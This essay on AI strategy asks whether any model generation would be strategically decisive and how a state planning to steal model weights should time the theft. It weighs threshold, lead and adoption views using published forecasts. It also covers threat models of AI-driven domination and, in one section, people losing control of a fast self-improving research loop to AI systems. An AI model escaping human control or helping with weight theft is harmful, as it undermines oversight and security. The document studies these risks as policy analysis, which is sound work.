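# Whether any single AI model generation will be strategically decisive, and what that means for a state waiting to steal one

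## What a decisive model would be, and the choice it gives a thief

A state that can probably steal a leading AI model only once has to decide when to do it. It can take today's best model, or wait for a better one and risk getting nothing if the company closes the way in first. The right choice depends on whether some future model will matter far more than the ones before it, and people who study AI strategy disagree about that. Some expect one model to give its owner a lead that no rival can recover from, while others think no single model will matter that much.

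The assumption that the state gets only one chance is reasonable, because a company that discovers a theft will look for the gap and guard its next model better. The more common view among people who have studied the question is that the state would get at least one chance. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that building the necessary defences might take about five years. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reported in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies were generally believed to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop a high-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Defences may have improved since these judgements were made. If they keep improving, theft will become harder each year and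 waiting will become riskier for the state.

Suppose today's model is worth V to the state, a later model would be worth W, and p is the chance that the way in still works when the later model arrives. On average, waiting is better than stealing now if p × W is larger than V. If p is 0.7, the later model has to be worth more than about 1.4 times as much as today's; if p is 0.3, it has to be worth more than about 3.3 times as much. This leaves out the use the state could have made of today's model in the meantime, which counts against waiting. Spies would have to estimate p, but nearly all the disagreement about AI is over V and W.

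### What the thief would copy

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short description of how to combine them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, using an enormous body of text and other data, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time.

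Almost all the expense of a model lies in training, the process of finding the right numbers. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model. RAND's report repeats estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the gap between training and running costs is still instructive. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

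According to RAND, someone who has copied a model's weights still needs its architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and many employees have to know it. An outsider might also infer it from the weights. The weights are easier to guard because they run to terabytes and few people need to read them in full. This is one reason RAND concentrates on them.

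Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. But the copy doesn't include the company's later improvements, and sooner or later it will be outdated by a new model generation, meaning a new frontier model, or a group of rival models of similar ability released close together, that replaces the previous best. The boundaries between generations are partly a matter of convention, since companies also release small updates in between, but the thief has this problem wherever the boundaries are drawn.

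### What "decisive" means

The term most people use here, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt his definition: a level of advantage, technological and otherwise, that suffices for "complete world domination". A state, company or AI system with this advantage could dominate all its rivals, even if they joined forces. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the holder might not do so. A cautious government, for example, might hold such an advantage for years without ever using it.

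This is a very high bar, and much loose talk about "winning" in AI falls short of it. The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is a useful test. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, led by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get through strong air defences. No one can settle a counterfactual like this, but the reply seems the better argument, because a handful of bombs is far from enough to control a continent. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project but still needed four more years to build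 its own bomb, Kokotajlo notes. So the bomb gave the United States a temporary military edge, and theft did not close the gap immediately.

A state seeking dominance would have to overcome several rivals that have nuclear weapons. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even massive economic and conventional military advantages from AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The invader would need either a first strike that destroys the other side's whole arsenal or a perfect defence, and it could not rehearse either under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, find other ways to deliver them or cut its systems off from outside networks.

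Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident than Fearon that deterrence would hold. AI-based intelligence work might locate missiles and submarines that are now hard to find, and autonomous weapons might knock out command systems very quickly. If Fearon is right, a model could transform its owner's economy and army and still not be decisive, because the owner couldn't disarm a nuclear rival.

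Leaders may believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology, whatever it can actually do. Theft depends on expectations too, so a state that wrongly thinks the next model will be decisive will wait to steal it just as long as a state that is right.

A commercial lead is weaker still. A company can take most of an industry's revenue without being able to coerce anyone, and its competitors can try again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if AI never gives a nation a decisive advantage, losing the race is much less frightening, because the losers may eventually catch up.

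### Jumps, speed and outcomes

Arguments about decisive models often run together three ideas that have little to do with one another.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend, usually expressed as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If a measure of ability has risen ten points a year and a single new model raises it by fifty, that model is a five-year discontinuity.

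Progress can be both continuous and very fast. This use of "continuous" owes much to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects that AI of overwhelming power will be preceded by slightly weaker AI that has already changed the world a great deal. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano's slogan for the future is "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Even at 10x, a decade of change would fit into a year, but no model would be far more powerful than its predecessor.

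Whether a model is decisive depends on how far it puts one party ahead of another, and how abruptly capabilities improve does not determine the size of that lead. If two rivals make the same leap in the same month, neither gains on the other. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive force, but it did not bring domination.

A smooth curve can also open a large gap, though this is less obvious. Kokotajlo's later self-criticism, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, describes two identical cars accelerating up the ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. Suppose each steadily gains three metres per second of speed every second. When the second car starts, the first is 13.5 metres ahead. Seven seconds later the gap is 76.5 metres, although the second car is still exactly three seconds behind. If capability is the distance travelled, a leader can keep pulling further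 ahead of a follower whose delay never changes.

Kokotajlo's original essay used this kind of reasoning to argue that fast, continuous progress could end in a decisive advantage. His evidence was historical, though he admitted he was not a historian. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If everything moved ten to a hundred times faster, the lead required would shrink from thirty years to between three years and four months. He put the chance that a single project would gain such a lead at 30% or more.

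In the review, Kokotajlo withdrew part of this. He had assumed that a lead of a given number of months would survive the acceleration, and he came to think that it usually would not. Suppose the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public work that everyone can read. Public work then drives most of the progress of both the leader and its rival, so the leader's lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He still thought a short lead could be enough, but he no longer thought a leader would easily keep one. A reader asked him whether power should follow the gap in ideas rather than the gap in time. He answered that it might, and conceded that his model was rough on that point. The question is still open, and it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether being six months behind is tolerable.

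In the 2014 reading group, Christiano thought that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Three views and where they part

On the *threshold view*, one generation, most likely the first that can automate AI research, crosses a capability threshold that gives its holder a permanent lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, presents the supporters' view that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

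On the *lead view*, advantage comes from being far enough ahead, so a rival one generation behind can still compete and no single generation is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this view plausible, and doubt that anyone will easily get that far ahead.

On the *adoption view*, power comes from using AI widely across an economy and its armed forces, which takes time, so even a large lead in models decides little in the short term. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think states are unlikely to be able to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly.

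These views differ on the size of the steps between generations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a climb through numbered levels. The threshold view requires some level N at which a state could dominate everyone who has only reached N − 1. The alternative is that domination takes a much larger lead, something like level 30 against level 15. A single giant step would give the thief the best reason to wait, provided it can tell which step that is. If the steps are small, waiting another generation gets the thief only a modestly better model, and it risks losing its access each time it waits.

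They also disagree about whether AI-driven research compounds. A model that finds more efficient ways to train models produces a better successor, which finds better ways still. Leads could then grow quickly, unless each round of improvement is harder to achieve than the last. Compounding makes a later model more valuable to a thief, but it also means the thief loses more by waiting, because a state that steals a research-capable model early could start a loop of its own.

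Finally, they differ on what a copy is worth to the thief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat theft as a reason to doubt that decisive leads will happen at all, since a competitor may always catch up by stealing the weights, provided it is skilled enough to use the model and improve it. That condition matters because even a perfect copy of a decisive model makes the thief at best its victim's equal on the day of the theft, and the victim keeps the researchers, chips and unpublished methods that produced the original. A state short of chips may be able to run far fewer copies than the owner. If the adoption view is right, what the state gains from those copies depends mostly on how well its own firms, ministries and armed forces can use a model, and they can start learning that on the model it could steal today.

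## The view that a model able to automate AI research would be decisive

Supporters of the threshold view expect AI models to build better AI models so quickly that whoever starts this loop first will be too far ahead to catch before anyone else can begin. The model that starts it would only have to be good at AI research, not at running factories or commanding troops, and people already do AI research almost entirely on computers.

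The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People have only recently tried to quantify it.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a very confident version of this view in 2024. In the Situational Awareness chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated that by about 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred employed by a leading company. He assumed that this roughly million-fold increase would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold, because the AI researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which at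 the rate he used would make training about 100,000 times more efficient. He compared this gain to the scale-up between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe the same loop mainly as a danger. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They illustrate the loop with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. They think that if the loop ran fast enough to produce superintelligence, its owner could gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over rivals, including nuclear ones. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but their nuclear deterrents still work. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic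 advantage. They add that even a loop that was not explosive might give its owner a lead lasting years or indefinitely.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was more tentative in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He imagined a world in which China could not get the millions of chips needed for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, so only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to make smarter ones, but he wrote that it was unclear whether such a world would last. His claim depends on China being short of chips. In his other scenario, China has the chips too and both sides have powerful AI. He worried that China would then put more of its talent and money into military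 uses.

Some of these people had money at stake. According to the New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside his essays. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that export controls are meant to hold back. Their arguments may still be right, but each step is worth checking.

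### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the steps in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. A company first trains an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. It then runs many copies to look for improvements in software, which means everything about an AI system except the chips: its architecture, training method, data and the tools around the model. Some improvements let each copy run on fewer chips, and others make each copy more capable. The company can then run more or better AI researchers on its existing chips, and these look for further improvements.

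This could be so fast because it can continue without anyone building new chip factories or power stations. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

A small part of the loop already exists. Fortune (2026) described an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent adjust the training code of a model. That model was much smaller and weaker than the agent, so the agent wasn't improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading AI lab to do something similar.

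Researchers find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or run better ones that increase output by the same amount. If *r* is 2, doubling total research effort makes software four times as good, and if *r* is 0.5, about 1.4 times as good.

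Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and four after another doubling. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Round | AI researchers | Papers needed if r is about 0.63 | Months taken | Papers needed if r is about 1.7 | Months taken |
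|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

With the lower r, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them, so each round takes 50% longer than the one before and progress slows. With the higher r, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so with twice as many researchers, each round takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the number of papers doubled each time, r would be 1 and every round would take two months.

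Taken literally, the fast case produces infinitely many doublings within eight months, because 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... adds up to 8. That is impossible, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

In this simple picture, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think that pace roughly matches the current yearly improvement in leading systems, though it would start from a far more capable AI. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, but the measurements are indirect.

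### What might hold it back

Researchers need chips to test ideas for improving AI software. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck. The best version of the objection he has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who argues that tens of thousands of academics contribute less to frontier AI than perhaps a thousand people inside the companies because the academics don't have enough computing power, and that automated researchers would have the same problem.

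Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on other problems, and that those who do study large models lack the companies' unpublished knowledge. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. His colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. This is a reasonable answer, but it's an estimate about a kind of researcher that nobody had yet worked with.

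If AI does only 70% of a researcher's job, people still have to do the other 30%, and their speed limits the whole project. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the last few tasks to delay full automation by a couple of years.

### How fast and how far it might go

In another Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the loop. They started from an AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They kept the number of chips constant and assumed that nobody would pause the work to make it safer or to understand what was happening. They then repeatedly drew random values for their inputs and counted how often progress reached a given speed. Three inputs affect the results most.

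| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room left for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The room for improvement sets a ceiling on how good the software can get, and in the simulation r falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at that ceiling. A minor fourth input accounts for two researchers working side by side making progress less than twice as fast as one.

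Davidson and Houlden put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years' worth at about 20%. They put the chances of the same gains within four months at about 40% and 10%. They considered 30 years of progress in one year very unlikely without a fundamentally new kind of AI. Even three years of progress in one would be a very large change, since three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3.

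All the inputs involve judgement. Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up using a few rough methods, including a survey of only five AI researchers, whose direct answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. Most of the methods pointed to a speed-up of more than 8 times for software progress, and Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower figure. They took r from measured progress in image recognition and then made five adjustments to it, partly by guesswork.

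The room for improvement is the least certain input. They assumed that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years of learning, so there should be at least that much room to improve. They then added guesses about how far AI could surpass human learning, for example through better teaching material or direct communication between copies. These guesses added between 4 and 14 further factors of ten, but they lowered the top figure from 14 to 10 because they suspected they had counted some gains twice. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

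The estimates depend largely on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest. Software alone would therefore have to improve six times as fast as before to give three years of overall progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to give ten. If the initial speed-up stayed constant all year, their range for it would put the chances of reaching these thresholds at about 60% and 17%. The full simulation gives nearly the same results, 57% and 18%, apparently because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out over a whole year.

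Acceleration matters much more over short periods. In the simulation, three years of progress happen in four months about 41% of the time, and ten years' worth 12% of the time. With a constant speed-up, those figures would be about 21% and zero. But when the parameters are in the middle of their ranges, the loop accelerates surprisingly little. Each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the available room is used. Typically, research speeds up suddenly and then progresses fairly steadily at the new speed.

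Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that AI 2027 forecasts about six years of progress in eight months, and the simulation gives only about a 20% chance of anything faster than that scenario. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

### Why one generation would stand out

Suppose two companies have the same chips and one is six months behind the other. The leader automates its research, and its software progress becomes eight times as fast. The follower still relies on people and needs six months to reach the point where the leader automated. By then, the leader is ahead by as much software progress as would have taken four years at the old rate.

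The follower can then start a loop of its own, and what happens to the gap depends on r. If r is still above 1, the gap keeps growing, even though the follower remains exactly six months behind on the calendar, like the second car in Kokotajlo's example. If r is 1, the gap stays at four years' worth. If r has fallen below 1, the gap shrinks. So being first to automate AI research doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. For that, either r has to stay above 1 for a long time, or the leader has to turn its temporary advantage into lasting power before the follower catches up.

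Aschenbrenner relies heavily on the second possibility. In Situational Awareness he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If the intelligence explosion were rapid, he thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from much better systems that might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

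The Gulf War is a weak guide here, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal, for example with tiny drones that sabotage launchers and huge numbers of missile interceptors. But somebody would have to build these, and Fearon's point that nobody could rehearse such an attack still applies.

He has a better reason for expecting one model to be far better than the last. Training a large model takes months, so a company in the middle of an explosion might do it only once or twice in a year. Its AI researchers would meanwhile find improvements through small experiments, and each new model would combine many of them. There would be fewer model generations, with larger steps between them. A thief that took the last model before such a training run could soon have one far inferior to the company's newest. But the company could instead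 use some of its efficiency gains to cut training from months to days, and the steps might then stay small.

Aschenbrenner's own timetable also makes the threshold look less sharp. He expected AI to make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least 3 times as fast a year later, and at least 10 times as fast a year after that. It would be hard to say which of several models had crossed the threshold, and a follower close behind would already have useful AI researchers. If the leader were working at 10 times the normal speed and the follower at 3, the gap would still grow each month by what would take seven months without AI, but the follower would reach full automation much sooner than it could with people alone.

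Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that automated AI research could fundamentally change AI and the strategic situation around it. But it could also just mean faster progress of the familiar kind, which "might not matter as much as many in the AI industry believe".

### Would rivals allow it?

A government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance would have a strong reason to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this. They expect states to threaten to sabotage AI projects that look like bids for dominance, by means ranging from covert disruption of training to physical attacks on data centres. They think these threats could deter anyone from trying, because such projects are relatively easy to damage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction,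 and believe the leading AI powers are already in it.

The historical examples don't entirely support this argument. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and both got the bomb. States may be more willing to attack a data centre than to start a nuclear war, but leaders tend to hesitate when the threat is uncertain and retaliation is likely.

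Rivals would also have to notice in time. A government can see a huge new data centre from a satellite, but a software explosion could happen on chips a company already owns. Eth and Davidson point out that chip counts would soon be a poor guide to what a company's AI could do, and that outsiders would need to follow its research and the systems it uses internally. Without that information, a rival might act too late or attack a company nowhere near the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more transparency about data centres and clear warnings before any escalation. These would help, but a company trying to pull ahead would have good reason to hide its best results.

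Aschenbrenner agrees that there would be a strong incentive to attack. He expects a limited period before someone gains an irreversible lead, during which he thinks states would be tempted to disable their enemies' computers. But he doubts that mutual restraint would last, because any country could race ahead with a secret crash programme. He would rather see the United States and its allies build a lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clear they would win, they would offer China a deal in which they shared the peaceful benefits and stayed out of its affairs.

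Until that offer came, China would watch the lead grow, and the larger the lead became, the stronger China's reason to attack before it was too late. Sabotage could work even if it only delayed the leader. In the example of the two companies, a six-month interruption just before the threshold would wipe out the whole lead.

The prospect of sabotage makes it less likely that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that the first automated researcher would be unimportant. Rivals would attack it because they thought it was important. A state with secret access to an AI company might have to choose between stealing the model and disrupting its training, since sabotage could easily expose that access.

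### Would anyone be in control?

The people who started a loop that fast might lose control of it, leaving the AI systems themselves as the winners of the race. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if someone began a full-speed loop with the best existing safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". Controlling the process requires controlling its first step, and present safeguards are only partly reliable. Nobody can safely rehearse the later stages, and the problem keeps changing as the AI systems improve.

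Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would go ahead anyway. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was losing to an adversary.

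Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously too, and his answer is again a long lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during the explosion, or devote much of its computing power to safety research. A country two months ahead would have no such margin. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that crossing the threshold first is enough. If the leader in the earlier example paused for six months as soon as it automated its research, the follower would catch up. Davidson and Houlden also assume no such pauses, so a careful leader should expect slower progress than they forecast.

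Aschenbrenner worries that a state with a stolen automated researcher could skip precautions and overtake the original owner. The state would also run a greater risk than the owner, because it would have the weights but not the people who trained the model and studied its behaviour. For a state deciding whether to wait, this reduces the expected value of the later model, W, since the model most likely to be decisive may also be the one it is least able to control.

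## The view that the length of the lead decides, not any one model

Aschenbrenner expects one threshold to matter more than any other, but he still wants the United States to reach it two years before China. People who hold the lead view think most of the advantage would come from those two years. A model gives its owner power over rivals only to the extent that their models are worse, and a state can survive having slightly worse models.

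### Level 30 against level 15

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that level 30 might dominate level 15 without any single step between them being decisive. Chess ratings work the same way. A player rated 30 points above an opponent can expect only about 54% of the points in a long match. Fifteen such steps add up to 450 rating points, and a player with that lead can expect about 93%.

A small improvement in a model can change the outcome more abruptly in war than in chess. An attack on a nuclear arsenal has to destroy all of it, and destroying 95% counts as failure, so a slightly better model might turn failure into success. Which model is good enough depends on the defender's level. If a level-22 model can just barely find every submarine that a level-15 rival can hide, the attacker may have to wait for level 23 when the rival is at level 16. The argument that the length of the lead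 decides therefore holds even for all-or-nothing tasks, as long as better AI helps the defender about as much as the attacker. If some model made possible a weapon that nobody near its level could defend against, the threshold view would be right about that model.

On this view, a decisive advantage is unlikely only if long leads are rare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect that they are. Citing Brundage and Werner, they suggest that each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. A state that still lags can steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres.

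Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim that these arguments are conclusive. AI might help companies secure their models against theft. Gains from better algorithms might also not diminish the way gains from more chips and data do. If each model found the next improvement more easily than the last, long leads could follow.

Theft differs from other ways of catching up because a state may manage it only once. If the length of the lead is decisive, the value of a theft is the size of the gap it closes. A state should care less about which model it takes than about how far behind it is when it steals. Waiting makes sense only if the gap is growing.

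Their answer to the prospect of an intelligence explosion is less convincing. They argue that a decisive advantage needs someone to hold it, and that very fast progress makes it more likely that no person or government stays in control. That is a good reason for a state not to count on winning. But a leader who did keep control could still pull far ahead, and a rival would be no better off losing everything to an uncontrolled AI than to the leader.

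### Leads in ideas and leads in months

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that an AI project could get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive, even if progress is gradual. He was responding to a more comfortable version of the lead view, in which many projects progress gradually and learn from each other through trade and theft, so the front-runner always faces rivals that are only slightly weaker and can combine against it. His argument required a lead of four months to three years. He thought leads of that length were already fairly common in technology, so a leading AI project would only have to keep one for a few years.

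The Industrial Revolution seems to count against this argument, because nobody took over the world during it. Kokotajlo explained that spies and imitators then had decades to copy from a whole economy, whereas an AI company can keep its ideas inside one organisation and has to do so for only a few years. He admitted that a company gives up sales by keeping its discoveries secret, and that employees may defect. But a leader also attracts talent and investment, gathers data from its users and can lobby for rules that hold back competitors. On balance, he expected leads to lengthen.

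His correction in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* depends on the difference between a lead in ideas, meaning the discoveries the leader has and its rival lacks, and a lead in time, meaning how long the rival would need to make those discoveries too. Suppose the leader holds secrets that its rival would take 36 months to find at today's pace. If everyone works ten times faster, the rival needs only 3.6 months. The lead in time has shrunk by nine-tenths even though no secret has leaked, and the leader would need ten times as many secrets to stay 36 months ahead.

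Whether it can collect them depends on how much of its progress it makes alone. Kokotajlo's two cars stay three seconds apart on the ramp because each relies entirely on its own engine. He then imagines a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of their acceleration, as public research might do for AI companies. If each engine adds 0.3 metres per second of speed every second, and the wind adds another 2.7 from the moment the second car sets off, the first car is 1.35 metres ahead when the wind starts. Seven seconds later it is 7.65 metres ahead, but the second car is now fast enough to cover that distance in about a third of a second.

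A similar calculation works for ideas. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can already use, including public ones. If a constant share *s* of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work, its stock of secrets grows by a factor of 10^*s* while everyone's pace rises tenfold. Kokotajlo did not calculate this, but his model implies roughly the following results for a leader that starts 36 months ahead.

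| Share of its progress the leader makes alone | Secrets it holds after the speed-up, in months of work at the old pace | Its lead at the new pace, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 45 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 72 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 114 | 11.4 |
| All | 360 | 36 |

Under Kokotajlo's rule, the lead required for domination falls from 30 years to 3 when the pace of progress rises tenfold. Both leads represent 360 months' worth of ideas at the old pace, so the rule effectively treats domination as requiring a fixed stock of secrets. In the table, only the leader that makes all its progress alone reaches that figure. A leader that makes half its progress alone would reach it if the pace rose a hundredfold, and one that makes 30% alone would need the pace to rise more than 2,000-fold. This fits Kokotajlo's revised opinion that a leader responsible for only a small part of general progress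 would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through the acceleration as to stretch a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

He still guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. On these figures, 30% would be too little unless the company began more than three years ahead or its share kept growing. Its share might well grow, because a company with better AI researchers than everyone else would do more and more of the world's research. This feedback loop matters to the lead view because it could end a leader's dependence on public work.

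### Companies and major powers

Paul Christiano's doubts were mainly about small organisations. In Katja Grace's reading group, he considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If AI made it 1,000 times as productive, its output would be worth about a trillion dollars, less than world military spending. Even a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize the assets of an economically dominant company than to let the company seize theirs.

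A large country starts from a much stronger position. Christiano told Kokotajlo that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" in technology and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less time as economic and technological progress sped up. The concession surprised Kokotajlo, who suspected that they had been talking past each other. He had pictured a company taking over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism made more powerful by technology, rather than fighting it. He noted that small groups often gain control of large ones.

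Christiano's concession applies to the case that matters most to a state considering theft. Even if a company owns the model, the state worries mainly about the government behind that company.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could pull ahead economically without any decisive model. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output. Larger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones. In Davidson's equation, an economy of initial size Y₀ reaches size Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, it is three times as large as its rival by the time it has doubled, and eleven times as large by the time it has grown tenfold.

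The equation models each country in isolation. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single larger economy, so a country with 25% of world output cannot outgrow the remaining 75%. Davidson thinks the United States might exceed 50% after developing advanced AI, and that America and its allies together already do. Still, he considers copying a strong objection. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country would lose a lot of trade, and its own companies would have good reason to resist. He thinks a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world this way, but that this is less likely.

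### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic, which builds frontier models, set out the lead view in *2028* (May 2026). The paper warns that calling the American and Chinese competition in AI a race can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic expects a continuing contest, but it also argues that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead of this size by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous".

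In the better of its two scenarios for 2028, the American government has tightened controls on advanced chips and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. American companies release models that are a large step up, comparable to Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

In the worse scenario, the controls stay loose or loosen further, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power moves in its favour. Anthropic evidently thinks a lead of a few months is too short to make up for adopting AI more slowly.

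Anthropic bases the longer lead mostly on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and train models that help to build the next ones. Kokotajlo's correction only partly applies to this reasoning. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, a rival will rediscover the leader's secrets sooner, but it will still have to build the chip factories.

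Anthropic has a clear interest in these conclusions. It competes with Chinese developers, is a target for distillation, and would benefit from the promotion of American AI abroad that it asks for. The scenarios are also arranged to suit the policies it recommends. They show good results if the government adopts those policies and bad results if it doesn't, and none shows China catching up despite tighter controls.

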